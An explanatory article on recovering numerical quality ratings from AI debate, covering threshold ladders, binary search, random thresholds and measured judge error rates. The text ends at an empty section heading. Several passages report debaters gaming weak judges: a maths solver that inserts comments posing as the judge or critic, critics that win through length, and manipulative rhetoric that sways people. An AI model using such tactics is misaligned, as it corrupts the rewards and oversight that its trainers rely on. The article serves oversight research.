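# Recovering quality ratings and utilities from yes-or-no and pairwise AI debates

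## What does an AI debate decide, and why is a number harder to get?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which the debaters learn from winning and losing, in the hope that honest argument will be the winning strategy. Debate is the best-known approach to scalable oversight, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes as the problem of finding a form of human feedback that keeps working when the AI is more capable than the human.

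Developers need a number because of how they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more. A program can work out the reward if the output is the answer to a maths problem or code that comes with tests, but much other work has no such check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small decisions with several defensible options, as well as unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that developers rely on labels from human experts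 and ratings from AI models for this fuzzier work. The labels are expensive, and a model in training can learn to exploit the ratings. Debate in its usual form does not produce a numerical rating that could serve as the reward.

### The game

In the basic game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements, then a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

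Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The method relies on the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

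A judge can rule on a question far beyond their competence because the debaters narrow the dispute as they go. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a debate over a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program). The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The code's author defends it by tracing through the function. The critic picks one step of the trace, a call to a library, and denies that the library behaves that way. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can then settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the pull request.

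In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues turned this narrowing into explicit rules. The debaters object to each other's sub-claims, and one contested objection becomes the topic of a new round. This repeats to a fixed depth, and the judge's decision about the last, very specific claim settles the whole debate. The step from that narrow claim back to the broad one can fail, notably when a dishonest debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. Much of the later theoretical work is about conditions that prevent this.

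### Why the verdict is a single bit

Debate theory borrows its tools from computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. That field works mostly with yes-or-no questions, called decision problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives examples such as whether some tour of a list of cities has a total length of at most *b*, and whether a number *x* has a factor other than 1 that is no larger than *y*. People normally want richer answers than yes or no, as Dalhousie University's course text *Decision vs Optimization* acknowledges. Theorists accept the restriction for two reasons. First, a decision problem can be treated as the set of input strings for which the answer is yes, and sets of strings are simple mathematical objects. Second, if the yes-or-no version of a problem is hard, the version that asks for the best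 value is at least as hard.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast procedure that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. They showed that optimal debate with such a judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can settle only problems in NP, a class that most theorists believe is much smaller. Later theory keeps the yes-or-no format. In the formal game of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater opens by outputting a single bit to claim that the answer is yes or no.

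Experimenters also have practical reasons to use binary verdicts. If every question has one correct answer, they can count how often the judge finds it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each multiple-choice question, and had each debater argue for one. Elasky and colleagues have the judge mark a proposed solution as correct or incorrect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge again tries to tell which debater is defending the right answer. A binary verdict also determines a winner, which a zero-sum game needs.

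Some debates in this literature have a number as their answer, but the verdict is still one bit. One of the 2018 examples is a debate about how many primes lie below some bound. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together determine the count for the upper half. Bob points to the half where he thinks she is lying, and they keep halving until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. If training has made Alice honest, her total is right. If she loses, the judge learns that her total was wrong but not what the correct total is.

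Irving and colleagues also considered having the judge award smooth scores instead of wins and losses, partly to offset any advantage of moving first, but they did not know how to ask for such scores. Elsewhere they suggested payoffs anywhere between −1 and 1, to discourage a losing debater from gambling. Both kinds of score would measure how well the debaters performed, which is separate from the quality of the thing under debate.

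### Credence, value and reward

Suppose a judge reads a debate about whether a report is good and puts the probability that it is at 0.7. This number is the judge's *credence*, the probability the judge assigns to a claim. It should not be recorded as the report's *value*, which is how good the report is on a scale from 0 to 1.

A judge's credence in a claim about a report's value depends on the wording of the question and on the evidence, but the value itself doesn't. If a report's value is exactly 2/3, a judge with excellent evidence should have a credence close to 1 that the value is at least 0.5 and close to 0 that it is at least 0.8. A judge who has learned nothing from the debate might put both credences at 0.5.

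Logicians similarly distinguish degrees of truth from degrees of belief. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the report is good" can be true to a degree, and the degree of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. Probabilities don't combine that way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*: the chance that the sun shines at noon and rain falls at midnight depends on how the two events are related, as well as on the chance of each. Degrees of truth therefore can't be read as degrees of belief, and a quality rating is closer to a degree of truth.

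Credence and value agree in one case, when the question is whether a claim drawn at random from a report holds. If two thirds of the report's claims hold and the judge knows this, the judge's credence that the drawn claim holds should be 2/3. This agreement depends on the question asked, and the judge's credence that the report is good need not be 2/3.

The *reward* is the score a debater receives in training, and it can be fractional even where the value cannot. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker AI judge. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic. The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and the solver's reward is its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic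 0.25. The 0.75 measures how consistently the judge sided with the solver. The value of the final answer is still 1 or 0, because the answer is either right or wrong.

Other scoring rules give different numbers for the same debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reward an agent according to the probability the judge finally assigns to its answer. They explain the method using the logarithm of that probability, which gives a score of about −0.36 for a credence of 0.7. In practice they prefer the Brier score, which penalises squared distance from certainty and gives −0.18 for the same credence, even though the quality of the item under debate is unchanged.

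### From labels to ratings

The same paper explicitly suggests, in its closing paragraph on future work, that debate might handle ratings. Its benchmark compares oversight methods by checking whether an agent earns more when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one, so each question's true answer is labelled +1 and its false answer −1. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that the labels could in principle be any values, including quality ratings or the utilities of behaviours (a utility is a number for how desirable something is). They did not test this, and their experiments used grade-school maths problems with right and wrong answers.

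In a benchmark, the experimenters already know the labels and use them to test whether the method rewards the right agent, but in training nobody has the labels and the method's purpose is to produce them. Replacing +1 and −1 with a scale from 0 to 1 is easy on paper, but somebody must still decide what question to ask the judge. One option is to keep the verdict binary and ask more than one question.

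Computer scientists call this a *reduction*, which means solving one problem with a procedure that answers questions of another kind. In a standard example, someone with a fast way to decide whether *x* has a factor no larger than *y* can use those yes-or-no answers to factor *x*. They can find the smallest factor by asking again with different values of *y*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* explain, then divide it out and start over. The textbook version assumes that the procedure never errs, but a judge in a debate sometimes does, and this causes much of the difficulty in applying the idea to debate.

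Two kinds of question are natural candidates. In a *threshold debate*, the question is "is the value at least *t*?", and in a *pairwise debate*, it is "is A better than B?" Both have precedents. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate over whether the value of a game is at most 4, and their vacation example needs only a judge who can compare two destinations at a time. Li and colleagues' running example is also close to a threshold debate. They treat a modelling assumption as justified if a majority of the published papers soundly support it, so the question is whether a fraction exceeds one half.

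### An example report

Suppose an AI writes a report with 96 claims that a judge could check one by one, and 64 of them hold. Let the report's value be the share of claims that hold, which is 64/96, or 2/3. This is a simplification because it treats every claim as equally important, whereas a wrong headline figure does more damage than a wrong footnote. The trainer does not know that 64 claims hold and wants to recover that number, at least roughly.

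Fifteen thresholds, at 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 90 true claims, divide the range into 16 levels: 0 to 5 true claims, 6 to 11, and so on up to 90 to 96. Neighboring thresholds are 6/96, or 0.0625, apart on the scale of value. A set of threshold debates about one item at rising thresholds is a *ladder*. A judge who never errs answers yes at the ten thresholds from 6 to 60 and no at the five from 66 to 90, which puts the report in the level from 60 to 65. The *margin* of a debate is the distance between the true value and the threshold. On this ladder it is 58 claims at the lowest threshold, 4 at the threshold of 60, and 2 at the threshold of 66.

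The debate at 66 could run like the one about primes. Alice argues for yes, that at least 66 of the 96 claims hold. She splits the claims into two halves and says how many hold in each. Her counts must add up to at least 66, but only 64 claims hold, so at least one count is too high, and Bob picks that half. They repeat the split on the half he picks, and after at most seven halvings they reach a single false claim that Alice counts as true, which the judge checks. Bob needs to know which half to pick each time, which may be hard when Alice's total is only two too high out of 96 claims.

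In a pairwise debate, the example report would beat a report of the same length with either 48 or 63 true claims. The verdict would be the same, although the difference in value is 1/6 in the first case and 1/96 in the second.

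## How can a number be turned into yes-or-no questions?

Suppose for now that the judge never errs, and that the trainer could hold a threshold debate at every point on the scale from 0 to 1. For the example report, whose value is 2/3, the judge would say yes at every threshold up to 2/3 and no at every threshold above it. The yeses would cover a stretch of the scale exactly 2/3 long. The same is true of any value *v* between 0 and 1, which gives the identity behind the whole reduction:

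*v* = ∫₀¹ **1**[*v* ≥ *t*] d*t*

The symbol **1**[*v* ≥ *t*] is 1 if the value is at least *t* (a yes) and 0 if it isn't (a no). The integral adds these up along the scale, so the value is the average verdict over all thresholds.

The thresholds can have different weights. A trainer who thinks that improving a report from 0.6 to 0.7 matters three times as much as improving it from 0.1 to 0.2 can give a yes in the upper band three times the weight. The weighted total is then the report's utility to the trainer, which may differ from its share of true claims. For any utility that starts at 0 and rises smoothly with the value, the right weight at each threshold is the slope of the utility there.

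Nobody can hold infinitely many debates, so the trainer has to choose which thresholds to use.

### A full ladder

The most direct method is to space the thresholds evenly and debate all of them. On the example report's ladder, the judge says yes at ten of the 15 thresholds, which are 1/16 of the scale apart. The true value therefore lies between 10/16, which is 0.625 or 60 of the 96 claims, and 11/16. If the trainer records the midpoint, the error is at most half a spacing, which is about 0.03, or three claims. No debate depends on the result of another, so the trainer can run all 15 at the same time.

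Machine-learning researchers have used ladders like this for decades to predict ordered categories, a task they call ordinal classification or ordinal regression. In *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification* (2001), Frank and Hall use the example of forecasting Cool, Mild or Hot. They train one program to answer "is it warmer than Cool?" and another to answer "is it warmer than Mild?" *K* categories need *K* − 1 such questions. Each program returns a probability, and Frank and Hall multiply the chance of "warmer than Cool" by the chance of "not warmer than Mild" to get the chance of Mild. Subtracting the second program's probability from the first's would be more natural, because with the product the three chances can add up to more than 1. If the programs give plain yes-or-no answers that agree with each other, both formulas give the same category.

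Frank and Hall tested the threshold method on 29 datasets whose answers were originally numbers, which they cut into three, five or ten ordered classes. They compared it with asking "is it exactly this class?" once for each class. With three classes, the threshold method was significantly more accurate on 10 datasets and significantly less accurate on 7. The counts were 16 and 5 with five classes, and 25 and 2 with ten. The threshold method's advantage was therefore clearest on the finest scale.

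Li and Lin simplified the last step in *Ordinal Regression by Extended Binary Classification* (2006). In their example, a film is rated on five levels from "do-not-bother" to "run-to-see", and the question "is the rank greater than *k*?" is asked for each *k* from 1 to 4. The predicted rank is one plus the number of yeses. They proved that if each level of error carries the same penalty, the predicted rank is off by at most the number of wrong answers. Two wrong verdicts anywhere on the 15-step ladder could therefore move the example report by at most two levels. The proof also covers unequal penalties, as long as the penalty never falls as the prediction gets further from the truth. A question then gets more weight if a wrong answer to it would add more to the penalty, although this more general bound may require answers that don't contradict one another.

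On eight benchmark datasets with ten levels each, one of Li and Lin's better versions was off by an average of 0.57 to 1.40 levels. Later researchers applied the method to neural networks. *Label Encoding for Regression Networks* (2022) lists estimating people's ages among its uses, and *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) applies it to the difficulty of exam questions. All these programs learn from examples already labeled with the correct rank. A trainer who uses debate has no such examples, so these results support the way the answers are combined more than any particular judge.

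### Searching for the value

With a perfect judge, most of the ladder is wasted. Once the judge has said yes at 60 claims, the verdicts at 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 54 are bound to be yes as well. *Binary search* avoids those debates by always putting the next threshold in the middle of the range that is still possible. For the example report it goes like this:

- At least 48 claims? Yes, so the count is between 48 and 96.
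- At least 72? No, so it is between 48 and 71.
- At least 60? Yes, so it is between 60 and 71.
- At least 66? No, so it is between 60 and 65.

Binary search gives the same answer with four debates as the ladder does with 15. Three debates can't always separate 16 levels, because three verdicts have only eight possible combinations. The difference grows with precision. Finding the exact number of true claims takes 96 debates with a full ladder and at most seven with binary search.

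The four debates have to take place one after another, because each threshold depends on the previous verdict. To save time, the trainer could hold three debates at once, at 24, 48 and 72, and then three more at 54, 60 and 66. That makes six debates in two rounds instead of four in four rounds.

If yes is 1 and no is 0, the four verdicts (yes, no, yes, no) give 1010, which is ten in binary and the number of yeses on the ladder. Binary search finds the value's binary digits one at a time. It may seem that the trainer could instead ask for all four at once, with debates such as "is the fourth binary digit of the value a 1?" That would take four debates in a single round, which is fewer debates than the ladder and fewer rounds than the search.

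The trouble is that debaters would have to argue about questions whose right answer can flip back and forth as a report improves. The first digit avoids this problem, since it is 1 exactly when at least 48 claims hold. But the fourth digit is 1 if the number of true claims is between 6 and 11, 18 and 23, 30 and 35, and so on through eight separate bands. A single additional true claim can also change every answer, since a report with 47 true claims has the digits 0111 and a report with 48 has the digits 1000. On the ladder, the same claim changes only the verdict at 48.

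Asking about digits also removes the easy cases. Alice can show that at least 6 of the 96 claims hold by pointing to six good ones. To show that the fourth digit is 0, she has to establish the count to within a few claims, with no large margin to rely on. A single wrong verdict on the first digit would also move the result by half the scale. *Label Encoding for Regression Networks* treats "greater than *k*" as one of many possible binary codes for a number. A designer of neural networks may have good reasons to choose another, since a network can learn an odd pattern of bands from data. But thresholds are much better for a human judge, who has to follow an argument about the pattern.

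### One debate at a random threshold

The trainer can also hold just one debate. To do this, the trainer draws a threshold at random, with every point from 0 to 1 equally likely, and sets the reward to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The judge says yes whenever the threshold is at or below the value, so the chance of a yes equals the value. For the example report, the trainer could draw a whole number from 1 to 96 and have the debaters argue about whether at least that many claims hold. Of the 96 possible draws, 64 lead to a yes.

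Statisticians call such a reward *unbiased* because its average over many draws is the true value. It is also very noisy. Its variance is *v*(1 − *v*), which is 2/9 for the example report, so a typical verdict is about 0.47 away from 2/3. Averaging reduces the noise slowly. To bring the standard error (the typical error of the average) down to 0.05, the trainer needs 2/9 divided by 0.05², or about 89 debates. A report with a value of 1/2, the worst case, needs 100. A binary search is far more efficient for rating one report, since it gets within about 0.03 in four debates.

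Much of the waste comes from drawing every threshold separately, which gives some parts of the scale several debates and others none. A trainer who wants an unbiased rating of one report can instead draw one random position and put a threshold at that same position within each tenth of the scale. The share of yeses among those ten debates is still right on average, and its standard error is at most 0.05.

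A single random threshold makes more sense when the trainer cares about many outputs together. If 1,000 reports get one debate each, the share of yeses estimates their average value with a standard error of at most 0.016. Reinforcement learning also averages over the rewards of many outputs. A model that maximises its expected reward under random thresholds also maximises its expected value, although the noise slows learning. The method cannot pick the best of eight similar reports, because several would get a yes and the trainer could not tell them apart.

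For the example report, the trainer could get the same odds more simply by drawing one of the 96 claims at random and having the debaters argue about whether it holds. The answer is again yes with probability 2/3. This works because the report's value is a share of claims, whereas a random threshold works for any value on the scale, including one that nobody knows how to split into parts.

### Random prices

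Economists have used random thresholds since the 1960s. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) set out to measure a person's utility, which they considered almost impossible to measure directly. In the usual form of their method, a person names the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The person buys the item at that price if it is no higher than the amount they named.

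*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents the method as a list of 2,000 questions. Each question offers a choice between a cheeseburger and an amount of money, which rises from $0.01 to $20.00 in one-cent steps. The experimenter picks one question at random and gives the person whatever they chose there. The amount at which the person switches from the cheeseburger to the money is the cheeseburger's value to them. The person has no reason to lie, because a false answer matters only if the experimenter picks that question, and then the person gets the option they like less.

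Healy uses the same kind of list for utilities. It is clear what it means for the example report to have at least 60 true claims, but less clear what it means for a behaviour to have a utility of at least 0.7, and the list helps define this. Healy sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $20 at 1, and replaces the sums of money with chances of winning $20. If the person switches at 40%, the cheeseburger has a utility of 0.4. A threshold debate about a behaviour could use the same method by asking whether the behaviour is at least as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The answer measures utility only if whoever sets the standard ranks gambles by their average utility, and economists know that people often don't.

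Healy's subjects determine all 2,000 answers, and the random draw gives them a reason to be honest. In debate, the draw saves work because the trainer holds only the debate that is drawn. The answers may also depend on how the questions are presented. Healy reports that in an experiment with Brown, subjects answered truthfully when each question appeared on its own screen, in random order, but not when they saw the whole list at once. A judge who sees every threshold on a ladder might likewise answer differently from a judge who sees only one.

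A field experiment found a larger discrepancy. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, offered water filters to 1,265 households in northern Ghana. About half named a bid before a random price draw, and the others got a plain offer at 2, 4 or 6 Ghanaian cedis, chosen at random. If both methods measured the same thing, the share who accepted an offer at 4 cedis would match the share who bid at least 4. Instead, acceptance was higher than the bids implied, by 18 percentage points at 2 cedis, 16 at 4 and 10 at 6. The gap was largest among the most risk-averse people, and among the least risk-averse it was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The threshold identity assumes that the value is the same however the question is asked, and with people that assumption can fail even for a water filter bought with real money.

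### One bit from each of many items

The closest precedent for a random threshold debate is *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI models whose answer probabilities are hidden from the evaluator. For each example, the evaluator may choose one threshold and learn whether the hidden probability is at least that high. This is easy with some language models because the interface lets users add a constant to the score of a chosen answer. If the evaluator lowers the score for "true" by 0.85, the model outputs "true" only if its original probability was at least 0.7.

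The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are by comparing each one with the outcome. Plaud and colleagues rewrite this score as a sum of penalties, one at each threshold, just as the identity rewrites a value as a sum of verdicts. Each penalty depends only on the outcome and on whether the probability reached the threshold, so testing one random threshold per example gives an unbiased estimate of the score. The extra variance is at most 1/3 per example, which adds at most about 0.02 to the standard error with 1,000 examples.

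Other quantities take more examples to estimate. A model is *calibrated* if, for instance, the statements to which it gives 70% are true 70% of the time. To estimate how far a model is from calibration, the evaluator has to compare neighbouring bands of the scale, and the noise builds up across the bands. With full access to the probabilities, the bound on the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−2/3), where *N* is the number of examples. With one bit per example, the rate is *N*^(−2/5). Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 32 times as many examples with full access and about 316 times as many with single bits. Plaud and colleagues leave open whether another estimator could do better.

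Plaud and colleagues also used the bits to correct four open-weight language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on reading questions and exam questions. The correction is a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. With one threshold query for each calibration example, it achieved over 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities allows. A method that searches for each hidden probability needed five or six queries per example to do about as well. If a model often made mistakes with high confidence, uniform thresholds gave unstable results, and drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 worked better.

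This is good evidence that a trainer who needs one correction for a whole model, or the average quality of a large batch, doesn't need to recover each number separately. However, the evidence applies to a perfect judge, because the hidden probability is a fixed number inside the model and the comparison with the threshold is exact, even when the two are very close.

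## How often does a single debate give the wrong verdict?

The ladder, the binary search and the random threshold all rely on a judge who never errs, but actual judges do. The *judge error rate*, *p*, is the probability that a single debate ends in the wrong verdict. Measured rates run from about 8% on logic puzzles to about 50%, no better than a coin toss, on expert questions that divide the debaters. A trainer also needs to know whether the judge errs towards yes or towards no, and whether the mistakes tend to be correlated.

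Experiments in 2024 left it unclear whether debate helps the judge. Khan and colleagues found that it helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller gains in maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues take this to suggest that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge hidden evidence rather than from better checking.

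### The 2025 benchmark

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who suggested extending debate to quality ratings, tested their benchmark on 100 grade-school maths questions. Each question came with its correct answer and a plausible wrong one written by an AI model. The agents were Claude and DeepSeek models, some of which had a calculator. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged every exchange.

Their measure, the *agent score difference*, is how much higher an agent scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They prefer this to the judge's accuracy. Current models usually choose to argue for the correct answer, so a judge who believed everything would often be right today but would give the models no reason to stay honest.

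With the Brier score, the difference can range from −2 to 2. It was 1.37 to 1.42 in the four versions of debate and 1.24 when the judge worked alone. In *consultancy*, where a single agent argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions, it was only 0.28 to 0.37. Half the difference is how much more credence the judge gives an agent's answer when it is true than when it is false, which was about 0.7 in debate and less than 0.2 in consultancy. When the judge read one argument and asked nothing, the difference was 1.23, so the questioning seems to have helped consultants mislead the judge.

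On grade-school maths problems, four turns of debate did not do significantly better than two. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the original theory predicts a benefit from longer debates only on harder problems, so these problems may be a poor test of whether length helps.

These scores don't determine the error rate. When both sides speak at the same time, a score of 1.42 means that the judge's average credence in the true answer was about 0.86. A judge could reach that average by giving the true answer 0.86 every time, and so never choosing the wrong side, or by always being certain but wrong 14% of the time. The highest error rate compatible with that average is about 29%.

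### Error rates on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues give the most detailed error rates. In their format, a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model marks the solution correct or incorrect. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

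The main measure, *macro-F1*, scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points.

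The table gives the wrong verdicts as a percentage of all verdicts, first in consultancy and then in debate. A false positive is a wrong solution that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct solution that the judge rejects.

| Debater / judge | Task | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 19.2 → 8.3 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
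| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30.3 → 19.3 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5 → 12.1 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1 → 16.9 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6 → 22.4 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

In the first three pairings, where debate helped, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and false negatives stayed roughly flat. Between one in twelve and one in five verdicts were still wrong.

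Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge made a table of test cases, wrongly treated the program as having a special rule for zero, and accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

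Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Where debate helped, leaving out the rebuttals changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts. Each threshold in a ladder may therefore need only one critique.

When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as large as the debaters, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a trainer who wants a lower error rate may need a better critic more than a better judge.

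### Harder questions and human judges

Error rates are much higher on questions that divide strong models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level questions on which two capable models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, much weaker models, answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. After a five-turn debate between the capable models, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, ranging from 32.6% to 69.2% across models and datasets. Their accuracy was 57.0% when they instead read separate explanations from the capable models, and 62.1% with the paper's proposed method, in which the capable models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers.

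These questions were selected to be hard, but a ladder also produces some hard questions. Two good debaters are unlikely to disagree sincerely about whether the example report meets a threshold of 6 true claims, but they may well disagree at 66. A benchmark's average error rate may therefore overstate the error at most thresholds and understate it at the one or two that determine the rating.

People also make many mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested people on scientific and technological topics that few know about, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view. Participants were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so they were still wrong about 42% of the time. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right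 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole pool.

AI judges in the same experiments started out more accurate, but debate didn't reliably help them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The experimenters also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general view of each topic. On average, reading both sides moved it slightly further towards what it already believed. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct view and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the mistaken one.

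### Errors in one direction

The table gives false positives as a share of all verdicts. Because most of the solutions were correct, this understates how readily the judges accepted wrong ones. Dividing by the share of solutions that were wrong shows that, after a debate, the five judges accepted between 22% and 47% of the wrong solutions. They rejected between 0% and 12% of the correct ones, so all five were more likely to accept a wrong solution than to reject a correct one.

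Suppose a judge with the same habits decides threshold debates. Let *a* be the chance of a yes when the right answer is no, and *b* the chance of a no when the right answer is yes. If the trainer draws thresholds at random, the expected share of yeses for a report of value *v* is

*v*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *v*)*a*

For the example report, the five judges would give averages between 0.73 and 0.81, equivalent to 70 to 78 true claims instead of 64. Holding more debates would only make the trainer more certain of the wrong number. The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over from code and logic and are the same at every threshold. This is unlikely, so the size of the shift is only illustrative.

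The same thing happens on a ladder. If a judge always gives this report credit for six claims that don't hold, the judge will count 70 true claims instead of 64, say yes at 66, and put the report one level too high. If the trainer repeats the debate at 66 a hundred times, the judge will say yes every time.

A trainer who knew *a* and *b* could solve the formula for *v* and remove the shift. To estimate them, the trainer would need some reports of known value, and the rates would have to stay the same afterwards. They may not, since a change in format made one judge, Opus 4.5, go from too strict to far too lenient. When it judged logic solutions with no further argument, 21.0% of its verdicts were false negatives and 16.0% were false positives. After the proposer had defended the solution, 2.5% were false negatives and 27.7% were false positives.

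If every output's reward shifted up by the same amount, training would hardly suffer, because the differences between rewards would stay the same. A shift that only some outputs get is dangerous, because the model can learn to produce those outputs. For example, in a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a maths solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or the critic's. By 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its answers, and the judge's reviews later shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Averaging eight votes from the judge did not prevent it.

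Adding a critic can also bias verdicts in the opposite direction. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words on the critiques stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

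Rhetoric affects people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI models. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon or fallacies. Verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right person. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, although training a debater would also select for rhetoric that sways the judge.

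### Judges who make the same mistakes

Asking several judges, or one judge several times, works well against errors that have no particular direction only if the mistakes are independent, and AI judges' mistakes mostly aren't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

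Statisticians express the loss as a number of effective votes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and instructions had a correlation of 0.36 and were worth 2.6. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new set of instructions.

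Repeated votes from a single judge are worth even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better, and sampled each judge up to five times. On one dataset, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula above, five votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth barely more than one, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3. The order of the answers also matters for pairwise debates. Even the best judges in the paper's bias test changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

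Those three measurements come from judges who rated items without hearing a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes experiments with panels that did hear one. Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy under any voting rule. Human panels gained more, with majority votes right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

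None of these experiments measured whether errors at neighbouring thresholds are correlated. They probably are when the same judge hears similar arguments about the same report. A judge who overrates the report at 66 claims would then be more likely to overrate it at 72, so 15 debates would provide less evidence than 15 independent ones.

### Right or wrong, but not how good

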